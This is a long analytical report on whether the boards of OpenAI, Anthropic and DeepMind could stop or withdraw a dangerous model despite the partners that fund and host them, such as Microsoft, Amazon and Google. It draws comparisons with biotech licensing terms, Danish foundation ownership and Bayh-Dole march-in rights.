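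The revenue share is a smaller burden. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under the April 2026 agreement stop at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion of sales. If OpenAI withdrew a model after that, Microsoft would lose no revenue-share payments, but it could still lose income from renting out computers and from its own sales of the model.

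In early 2026, OpenAI warned prospective investors that Microsoft supplied a substantial portion of its financing and computing power. The disclosure was routine but accurate. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI's computing power over a safety dispute, it would risk about a tenth of its own revenue, the rest of the $250 billion, and the value of its shares in OpenAI.

Microsoft is therefore unlikely to threaten openly to cut OpenAI off. It could apply pressure more quietly by delivering new capacity slowly, if the contract allows it, or by refusing a favour that OpenAI needs. OpenAI would find it hard to prove that a delay was a response to its board's decision.

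### Whether more partners free the board

OpenAI has found other sources of money and computers. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, the technology company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The venture planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. In OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each.

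These partners have already made Microsoft less powerful. OpenAI raised the February money without Microsoft and won the freedom to sell through Amazon two months later. A laboratory with one supplier could not have negotiated like that. New investors and new sources of computing were also among the CMA's reasons for concluding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

But each new partner may become another company that the board cannot refuse. Whether it does depends on how many partners OpenAI could lose and still operate. Suppose that each partner has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing its support to resist a halt, and that the partners decide independently.

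| OpenAI's position | Chance that it can go ahead with the halt |
|---|---|
| One partner, which it cannot lose | 80% |
| Four partners, none of which it can lose | 41% |
| Four partners, and it can manage without any one | 82% |
| Four partners, and it can manage without any two | 97% |

With these numbers, the board is weaker with four partners than with one if OpenAI needs all four. If OpenAI can afford to lose one of them, the board is about as strong as it was with a single partner. The board becomes much stronger only if OpenAI has enough spare money and computing power to lose two.

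OpenAI probably has little computing capacity to spare. Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2024 that nearly everyone had less AI capacity than they needed to meet demand, and OpenAI has kept signing very large contracts since then. The partners are poor substitutes for one another. SoftBank mainly provides money. Nvidia makes chips that Microsoft and Amazon rent out in their own data centres, so a dispute with Nvidia could affect OpenAI's supply from both. The FTC's staff note that Nvidia's widely used programming software works only with Nvidia's chips, which makes it harder to move work to the chips Amazon designs.

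The assumption that partners decide independently is also optimistic, because all of them profit when OpenAI grows and all might object to the same halt. If they always agreed, four partners would give the board the same 80 percent chance as one. Having several suppliers protects OpenAI well against a demand that benefits only one of them, such as Nadella's objection to directors with ties to Amazon or Google, but much less against a shared wish to keep a profitable model on sale.

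SoftBank could threaten to withhold money, but without a licence and a copy of the weights it could not keep a withdrawn model running, as Microsoft probably could. New suppliers do not help the board recall a model that Microsoft already has, but they can help it withhold a new one. If the Safety and Security Committee refused to give Microsoft a new model and Microsoft responded by slowing its supply of computers, OpenAI could continue part of its work on Amazon's computers.

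## How Anthropic and DeepMind dealt with their large partners

Anthropic takes money and computing power from Amazon and Google but gives them shares that carry almost no votes, which shows how far a laboratory can go in keeping partners out of its boardroom. DeepMind, by contrast, sold itself outright to Google in 2014, then spent years trying to recover some independence.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

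Seven co-founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, on October 26, 2026. It amended the prospectus on November 2, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

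The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, owns the company's only share of Class T stock. The share pays no dividend and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by itself. It would have to persuade its four directors to dismiss him, and replace any who refused.

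This majority disappears when one of the trust's seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, so they had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the directors had split three to three over withdrawing a profitable model, Amodei would probably have decided.

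Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission against other interests, including those of shareholders. The cover of its prospectus describes no rule like OpenAI's, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. An Anthropic director who weighed lost sales against a moderate danger would probably be doing what the law requires, while an OpenAI Group director who did the same would be violating that company's certificate of incorporation.

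Anthropic has one safeguard that OpenAI's agreement with California lacks. According to loops, Anthropic's pre-listing certificate required the company to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transfer before the partner received the model.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus gave the founders no special voting power. The company added such power in a later amendment, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven drafts. By September, Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the change, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

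The founders' power comes from a single share of Class F stock, owned by a company whose members are the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Those matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide.

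Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share has no fixed expiry date, but it disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members of the holding company for 90 days.

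Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together they own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledge weakens their personal motive to put profit first, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want a high share price. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar conflict.

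### Overruling the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a remedy in case the experiment went wrong. But loops found no such provision in the certificate. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, so the supermajority provision was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

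The listing seems to have given this power to people inside the company. According to a close reading in the newsletter thezvi, the prospectus lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic allots almost entirely by how many shares each person has pledged to charity. Class E ends when Class F does. The trust will probably run Anthropic once enough founders have left, according to the same newsletter.

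If that reading is right, a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 would go differently at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's staff could side with the founders and overrule the trust while keeping their jobs. The directors would still lose, but no partner would need to act.

This arrangement need not harm the mission. Employees who have given away much of their equity may be good judges of whether the trustees still serve it, and the founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. But the trust exists to check the founders, and it is weakest when the staff agree with them, which could be most of the time at a company whose staff mostly joined because they admire its leaders.

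The trustees' power should increase as founders leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. An outside investor seeking control would then need several annual elections to replace the directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit. These provisions protect the company well against a hostile buyer in the 2030s, but they do not affect a model that a cloud company already runs.

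### What Amazon and Google hold

Amazon and Google own Class N stock in Anthropic, which has the full financial rights of an ordinary share but no vote except where the law requires one. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's Class N stock, despite the shared name. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares.

The Tech Portal reports that each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google also agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes while the securities regulator was reviewing the prospectus. Notes are debt, and Anthropic has issued many that convert into shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Microsoft then joined four chip companies in buying $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

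Neither Amazon nor Google has a seat on Anthropic's board. Popular AI (2026), a commentator's newsletter, points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. Google had little formal influence before the listing either. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that it owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or board observer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had concluded in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over the company. It did find that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI.

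Anthropic gave Amazon and Google no ordinary vote when it added its founders' share or when it went public, whereas OpenAI had needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Amazon and Google may still have vetoes under private contracts, since Federal Trade Commission staff found that some cloud companies had acquired control rights in their AI partnerships.

### Claude on other companies' computers

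Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, Amazon runs the model. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies an outside developer's software into accounts that its own staff operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts or see customers' prompts or the model's answers. If Anthropic's directors voted to withdraw a model from Bedrock, Amazon's engineers would have to carry out the decision.

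When Microsoft began offering Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, the model ran on infrastructure Anthropic operated, and Microsoft handled access and billing. Anthropic could switch that service off itself. Whether Anthropic directly controls a model can therefore depend on which cloud company sells it.

Anthropic writes the usage policy for its customers and cuts off those who break it. According to Legal 500, it warned investors that its revenue figures include sales to such customers before they lose access. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock are harder for Anthropic to police. If one of them used Claude to plan a cyberattack, Amazon would have the records, and Anthropic would depend on Amazon to notice the misuse or share the records.

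Anthropic's power to make a cloud company stop running a model depends on their contract, as OpenAI's does with Microsoft. Cloud companies regularly retire old models on a schedule agreed with the developer. An emergency withdrawal would strain the relationship much more, because customers would have no time to prepare and the cloud company might doubt that the danger was real.

### Several clouds instead of one

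Anthropic sells through several clouds, so it can negotiate from a stronger position than OpenAI had in its early years with Microsoft. If Amazon demanded an early copy of a new model, Anthropic could refuse and launch it with Google. Amazon would lose customers to Google while the dispute lasted. This threat works best before Anthropic hands over the model.

Having several clouds helps less with a recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic serves 40 percent of a model's use itself and three clouds serve 20 percent each, and that each cloud independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to withdraw the model. On average, the withdrawal reaches 88 percent of the use, the same as if a single partner with the same chance of agreeing served all 60 percent. But the chance that all three clouds agree is 51 percent, compared with 80 percent for the single partner. Anthropic would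 therefore be better off with one partner if one determined user could cause the harm through any remaining service.

Anthropic can lower this risk by keeping the model on its own infrastructure, as it did for Microsoft. This would be somewhat less convenient for customers who want their data to stay inside Amazon's systems, and Anthropic would have to find the computers itself. These drawbacks give the company a commercial reason to accept the arrangement that leaves its board with less control.

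### Whether Anthropic could afford to stop

Anthropic is committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in thezvi. The total of $252 billion is close to the $250 billion that OpenAI promised to spend with Microsoft alone. If Anthropic withdrew a model, it would still owe all three companies the full amount. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing and infrastructure totaled about $895 billion.

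The company has plenty of money to keep paying during a halt, though. At the end of September 2026 it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of its commitments that fall due within a year, although it would also have to cover salaries and other costs. Anthropic expected to receive another $79.4 billion from the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

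Much of this money came from partners, but they cannot threaten to withhold what they have already paid. Microsoft had more power over OpenAI when OpenAI's next research project depended on Microsoft's next investment. Amazon and Google can still slow the delivery of computers, which Anthropic could not quickly buy elsewhere while chips are scarce, but that would put their own revenue and shareholdings at risk.

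Even if Anthropic can afford a halt, it may not want one. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. The newsletter thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Both can be true if Anthropic would delay a model it thought dangerous but not hold back a safe one to give society more time. Anthropic has at least warned investors that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports.

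### Why the trust may be weak anyway

Critics of the trust mostly do not discuss Amazon and Google. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article published four days before the prospectus, describes the trust as a powerful body whose terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Two weeks before that article, loops made the same complaint and raised the possibility that an unpublished voting agreement obliges the trust to choose directors in a certain way. Without access to such an agreement, investors and regulators cannot tell whether the trustees are free to choose.

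The trustees may also lack the knowledge to use their power. thezvi wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic intends the trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 became known through work in that field. They were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

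That criticism has some force, because trustees who cannot judge a danger themselves will rely on Anthropic's executives to explain it. The executives then make most of the real decisions, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the trustees' job is to choose good directors, and an experienced judge of people may do that better than a machine learning specialist. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has at least had to decide whether a product with great benefits is safe enough to sell. The trust elected him, and loops infers that it elected Liddell too.

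The months-long vacancy on the board is harder to defend. The trustees didn't need outside approval to appoint a director, and no partner is known to have obstructed them. By leaving the seat empty, they failed to use their main power and gave up their majority while Anthropic was rewriting the rules on who controls it. They may have been looking carefully for the right person or waiting for the new structure.

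The founders' control may make up for some of this. If all seven care about the mission more than money, a fixed majority of votes lets them resist investors for as long as they stay, and the trust matters mainly as a safeguard for later. That argument depends on the judgment of a few people who also run the business and compete with OpenAI and Google. Trusting their character is reasonable, but it protects the mission less than a board that could overrule them would.

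### DeepMind's search for independence

Google is a non-voting investor in Anthropic but owns all of DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in January 2014. As part of the sale, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly asked Google to promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee AI. Google never published a list of the board's members. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk present. Four months later Musk helped to launch OpenAI as a rival.

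DeepMind may also have had a much stronger promise. In 2019 The Economist's magazine, 1843, reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement at the time of the purchase, and that it would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. One source told the magazine that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind did not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this account depends on anonymous sources.

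On paper, that was a better deal than OpenAI's board ever had with Microsoft. DeepMind's agreement reportedly took AGI away from the company that owned the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's 2019 licence only excluded AGI from what Microsoft could use. But Google could appoint and remove DeepMind's directors, who would have had to sue Google if its executives had ignored the agreement. The ethics board might have sued instead, if the agreement gave it that right, but its members reportedly included three Google employees.

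DeepMind's founders seem to have seen this weakness, because they spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A Google council made up mostly of senior executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to the newspaper.

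DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its revenue came from other companies in the Alphabet group, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned and taken colleagues with them, which would have hurt Google badly. But Google owned everything they had built, so they would have had to start again with another company's computers. OpenAI's staff could threaten to resign together in 2023 because Microsoft had a licence to use what they would leave behind.

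Hassabis may have gained more influence by staying. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. He now leads the development of the models that Google sells, which gives him a great deal of authority over them, but only for as long as Google wants him in the job. The promise about military use has lasted less well. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

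Google's ownership of DeepMind does solve one problem that OpenAI and Anthropic have. Google makes its models and runs them on its own cloud, so its executives can withdraw a model from every Google service with one decision, without needing a partner's consent or risking a dispute over a licence. But those executives work for ordinary shareholders, and nobody at DeepMind has a legal right to make the decision in their place.

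### The three laboratories compared

The arrangements differ most in who can choose the directors and who can switch off a model already on sale. Anthropic has kept its partners furthest from choosing directors, but it is little better placed to switch off a model on Amazon's cloud than OpenAI is with Microsoft.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the rest | Google |
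| Directors' duty on safety | Only the mission counts | Balance the mission, shareholders and people affected | No separate duty to a mission |
| Partner's formal power | Microsoft can vote to remove directors but not appoint them | Amazon and Google have almost no votes | Google owns the company |
| What the partner may run | Microsoft: models and products through 2032, very probably from its own copies | Amazon runs its own copies of Claude; Microsoft first sold a service that Anthropic ran | Everything |
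| Who can stop a model on sale | OpenAI on its own services; Microsoft on its copies | Anthropic on its own services; Amazon on Bedrock | Google, on all its own services at once |
| Who can defeat the mission's guardians | Staff with another employer to go to, as in 2023 | Founders and employees together, on one reading of the prospectus | Google, as in 2021 |
| Promised spending on partners' clouds | $250 billion with Microsoft, plus other suppliers | $252 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | None; Google supplies the computers |

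## How licensors in other industries keep control

Small biotechnology companies regularly license drugs to partners many times their size and keep control of important decisions, at least when they have enough money to bargain. In Denmark, foundations have controlled large companies for decades while owning a minority of the shares. Both cases are good evidence that a small or mission-bound owner can stay in charge. These methods carry over only partly to AGI, because a general-purpose model is easier to copy than a drug and has far more uses.

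### The terms of a drug licence

In a typical alliance, a biotechnology company does the early research, and a large drug company pays for it and later sells the product. The licensor can keep some control through several kinds of term:

- A field-of-use limit lets the partner use the drug only for named purposes. If the licence covers cancer and the partner wants to sell the drug for arthritis, it needs a new licence.
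- A milestone is an event, such as the start of a clinical trial, that triggers a payment. A contract can also tie the partner's rights to milestones, so that a partner that misses a deadline loses the drug.
- A joint steering committee, with members from both companies, makes the decisions that the contract could not settle in advance. If the members cannot agree, one company may have a casting vote, perhaps the licensor on research and the partner on marketing.
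- An audit right lets the licensor inspect the partner's records to check what it has sold and for what use.
- A termination right ends the licence, either after a serious breach or whenever one side chooses. Under a reversion clause, the rights to the drug then return to the licensor, often with the partner's trial data.

A license clause can also return rights to the licensor after a merger. *Change of Control*, from the trade publication *In Vivo*, mentions a rheumatoid arthritis drug that might return to its developer under such a clause.

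Field-of-use limits work best when both sides know exactly what they are licensing. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) quotes a 2001 contract between Isis Pharmaceuticals and Eli Lilly that identified a cancer drug by a numbered sequence in a patent. But more than a third of the 584 agreements in the study named no specific product. In a 1999 contract, for example, Cubist and Novartis agreed only to look for new ways to attack bacteria, and a joint committee would decide how to use Cubist's technology.

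A contract is more likely to include a right to terminate when the work cannot be described precisely. In 39 percent of the agreements, the company paying for the research could terminate without citing a specific event, and in 11 percent it also kept broad rights to the results. Lerner and Malmendier explain that the company may see researchers drifting towards other projects but be unable to prove it in court. Their model includes a payment on termination, which discourages the company from terminating for a bad reason.

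These exit rights mostly protect the partner. A laboratory's board would want the same rights, because it too might see a danger it could not prove to a judge.

### Money and control rights

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, studied 200 biotechnology alliances signed between 1980 and 1995. They identified 25 control rights, such as managing clinical trials or manufacturing the product, and counted how many each contract gave to the company that paid for the research. Research companies with more money gave away fewer rights. In one regression, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity was associated with giving away about one fewer right.

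However, financial strength predicts the outcome of any single negotiation poorly. In the supplementary regressions, financial strength and the other included factors explained at most a tenth of the variation in the number of rights. The count also weights every right equally, although the right to end a project matters much more than the right to delay a scientific publication.

The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, concludes that the drug company normally keeps "the vast majority of control rights". That seems too strong. The regressions imply that even a biotechnology company with no equity and no relevant patents would have given up only about ten of the 25 control rights. But the drug company did usually get the right to shelve a project. For each of the other rights, at least 86 percent of the contracts that gave it to the drug company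 also gave the drug company the right to shelve. Biotechnology companies worry that a partner will abandon their drug, whereas a mission-bound board worries that its partner will refuse to stop, so a contract that satisfied a biotechnology company might not help the board at all.

ALZA, a Californian company that developed ways of delivering drugs, had little more than $1 million in the bank in January 1978 and was spending $2 million a month more than it received. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy agreed to an alliance, but took eight of ALZA's eleven board seats, 80 percent of the votes and a veto over other alliances. ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, feared that a partner would exploit ImmuLogic's weak finances, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991 before announcing its alliance that December. It kept an equal role in planning the American marketing.

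A company may also have to pay for control. When Repligen licensed an early treatment for inflammation after heart attacks to Eli Lilly in 1992, it kept the right to manufacture the drug but accepted a lower royalty than the companies had first planned.

OpenAI's experience partly fits this pattern, since it won the freedom to sell through Amazon two months after raising money without Microsoft. Money gives a laboratory bargaining power, but its board must still choose to use some of that power to negotiate safety terms instead of commercial ones.

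Ciba-Geigy found that formal control of ALZA was not enough. According to Lerner and Malmendier, it could guide 90 percent of ALZA's research through review panels that its representatives dominated. Yet ALZA's scientists went around the panels to Ciba-Geigy's senior officials, and published work that Ciba-Geigy thought belonged to the alliance. The companies separated at the end of 1981. ALZA, the smaller company, had kept much of the real authority because its scientists did the work. An AI laboratory has the same advantage with models it has yet to build, but not with a finished model that a partner can run without help.

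### How the alliances turned out

*Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) examined the results of 200 alliances from the same years. Alliances signed when biotechnology companies could raise little money from investors were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner, and were significantly less successful. The two sides were also more likely to renegotiate them if financial markets improved. An earlier version (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) attributed the poor results specifically to alliances signed in those lean periods that gave the larger partner most of the control.

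According to economic theory, an alliance creates more value when the side whose work matters most has control, but a research company that is running out of money may not be able to insist on it. If the theory is right, the partner may also gain by taking less control, which would help a laboratory argue for keeping more.

Other explanations are possible. Companies that signed in bad years may have had weaker drugs, which would have failed under any contract. The renegotiations suggest that the original terms reflected hard times, but the smaller company may simply have gained bargaining power. The successes were also few. Lerner and Malmendier report that only 14 percent of the 200 alliances, or about 28, had produced an approved product by the end of 1998.

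The larger problem for a mission-bound board is how to define success. Both partners in a drug alliance want an approved drug. If OpenAI's board used its control to keep a dangerous model off the market, the partnership would look like a failure by that measure, even though the board had done its job.

### Why a model is harder to control than a drug

A regulator must approve a drug before a licensor's partner can sell it. The partner may promote the drug only for approved uses, though doctors may prescribe it for others. Trials take years, so a steering committee that meets every three months has plenty of time to object. General-purpose AI models need no such approval in the United States.

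A partner could also change a model between meetings of such a committee. Suppose the partner needs two weeks to retrain and launch a new version, and may start at any time. By the committee's next meeting, customers would have had that version for more than four weeks on average.

Field-of-use limits are also harder to apply to a general model. A licence could forbid weapons work, but the same coding assistant might write guidance software for a delivery drone or a missile. The partner might not know which one its customer was building, and neither side could list every dangerous use in advance.

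A licensor that manufactures the drug it licenses has a practical check on its partner, because it can withhold supplies. Eli Lilly would have depended on Repligen for supplies, so Repligen could have stopped supplying it without a court order. An AI developer lacks this check on a partner that has a copy of the model's weights, because the partner needs no further supplies.

### A foundation with most of the votes

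The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, with about 28 percent of its capital and 77 percent of its votes. Each of the company's A shares carries 100 votes and each B share carries ten, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. A company wholly owned by the foundation holds all the A shares, which made up 24.07 percent of the capital and 76.02 percent of the votes in November 2024, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

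The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares and, according to the foundation, oblige it to keep a controlling interest. Issuing new shares could dilute that control, but only very slowly. Even if Novo Nordisk sold only B shares, all to outsiders, it could issue about 1.7 new shares for every existing share before the foundation lost its majority of the votes.

The foundation used this power in 2025, after Novo Nordisk had issued several profit warnings and lost ground to Eli Lilly in the obesity market. It wanted to change much of the company's board, while the directors preferred to add a few people with particular skills. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that the two sides could not agree and that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected four new directors at a meeting on November 14. The new chair, Lars Rebien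 Sørensen, also chairs the foundation. *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025) calls this dual role unprecedented in the company's history.

Some investors protested but could not win the vote. *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained on Sørensen's appointment and planned to do so again when he stood for re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection. The fund held 1.6 percent of the company.

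A foundation can defeat a board and unhappy investors while owning much less than half of a company. Novo Nordisk's foundation succeeded where OpenAI's directors had failed in 2023, partly because no partner was ready to hire the company's roughly 78,500 employees and keep making its drugs.

But the foundation was trying to restore sales, not to take a profitable drug off the market. Its two stated objectives are to provide a stable basis for the companies' commercial and research activities and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. At the shareholders' meeting, Sørensen promised that as chair he would look after the interests of all shareholders, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). OpenAI's board may have to act against shareholders' interests.

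The foundation was also choosing the directors of a company it controls. OpenAI's Foundation can do that too, but neither foundation can replace a licensee's directors. Replacing a board in 24 days is fast, but it could still be far too slow if a partner were already selling a dangerous model.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Danish foundation-owned companies generally do well. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that they had more stable ownership than other Danish companies, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. They also have higher survival rates. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996), an earlier study of the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the others.

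The results suggest that a company can prosper without outside investors who can force it to put profit first. They are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes the success, because founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already strong. Thomsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a correction that nine such foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research. Because these funders had an interest in the results, independent replication would be valuable.

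IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and stayed financially competitive. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review, reports that they tend to pay employees well and dismiss them less often, but notes that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

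Most of these benefits come from patience. A foundation that accepts lower profits this year for a stronger company in ten years may never have to choose between the business and its mission. But a board that withdraws an AI model takes an immediate loss, and the decision may bring no later commercial gain. Low debt is a more useful lesson for such a board, because a company with few fixed payments can better survive the loss.

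### A power the American government keeps in reserve

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with American government money. The agency that paid for the research keeps "march-in rights", which allow it to make the owner license the invention to someone else. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. The agency can use these rights only on certain legal grounds, such as the owner's failure to bring the invention into use or an unmet health or safety need.

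By August 2025 no agency had ever forced a licence this way. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, had refused every petition. In 2010 it refused one over a shortage of Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare disease, because another manufacturer would have needed years to test its version and get it approved. In 2023 it refused one over the price of the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, partly because the procedure was long compared with the patent's remaining life. On some grounds, including failure to bring an invention into use, the agency must also wait until the owner has exhausted its appeals before forcing a licence.

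The power may still have some effect as a threat, because an owner that fears losing its exclusive rights may work harder to supply patients. Outsiders would not see the shortages this prevented, so the effect is hard to test, but 45 years without a forced licence must have made the threat less believable.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to use march-in rights against Harvard University's patents during a wider dispute between the university and the Trump administration. Microsoft had a similar reason to fear the old AGI clause, because OpenAI could have invoked it for commercial gain. If the holder of a reserved power might use it in unrelated disputes, the other side will try to narrow or remove it.

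March-in rights also differ from what OpenAI's board needs, because they add a licensee so that more people can use an invention, whereas the board would want to stop a licensee from using one. The delays are still relevant, since a right to recall a model would do little good if it took effect only after years of appeals.

### Terms that would still work for a model

Of the controls that licensors keep, the right to manufacture applies best to AI. The equivalent for an AI laboratory is to run its own model and let the partner sell access, as Anthropic did when Microsoft first offered Claude through Foundry. The laboratory can then stop the service without having to recover copies of the model. It might have to accept less money, as Repligen did, and it would need enough computers to run the service.

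Milestones would also work well, because they apply before the partner has the model. A contract could make each delivery depend on the approval of the laboratory's safety committee, with no penalty for delay. The committee would have to judge each new version separately, since a version that can control other software might be dangerous even if an earlier one was safe as an office assistant.

A termination right would need broad wording and a fast procedure. Lerner and Malmendier note that a court can reject a termination for breach if it finds no breach, but would almost never second-guess a company's judgment that continuing was "unwise". A right to suspend a model whenever the board believes it is unsafe would therefore be much stronger than one that requires the board to prove danger.

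Microsoft might accept OpenAI's right to suspend deployment if OpenAI had to pay for using it. Suppose a suspension costs Microsoft $20 million a day. If OpenAI had to pay half of that, a 30-day suspension would cost it $300 million, and Microsoft would have less reason to fear that OpenAI would invoke safety just to win back customers. The payment should not cover Microsoft's whole loss if that would deter the board from a justified suspension.

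A joint committee can help if the model stays off during its discussions. The laboratory could suspend the model immediately, and the committee would then have, say, three days to decide whether to restore it. If the model stayed on until the committee decided, a partner that wanted to keep selling it would benefit from delay. The laboratory would also need the tie-breaking vote on safety, which OpenAI is not known to have on the joint Deployment Safety Board.

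Field-of-use limits would work better if they restricted what the partner does rather than what its customers intend. A contract could forbid the partner from retraining the model, moving it outside named data centres or passing the weights to another company. An auditor could check computer records for breaches of these limits much more easily than judge the purpose of millions of requests. Audits would not reliably find a hidden copy, but a large public company would risk a great deal by keeping one.

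OpenAI could get these terms most easily from new distributors, which don't have a model yet. Microsoft already has rights through 2032, so it would probably want something in return for each new restriction.
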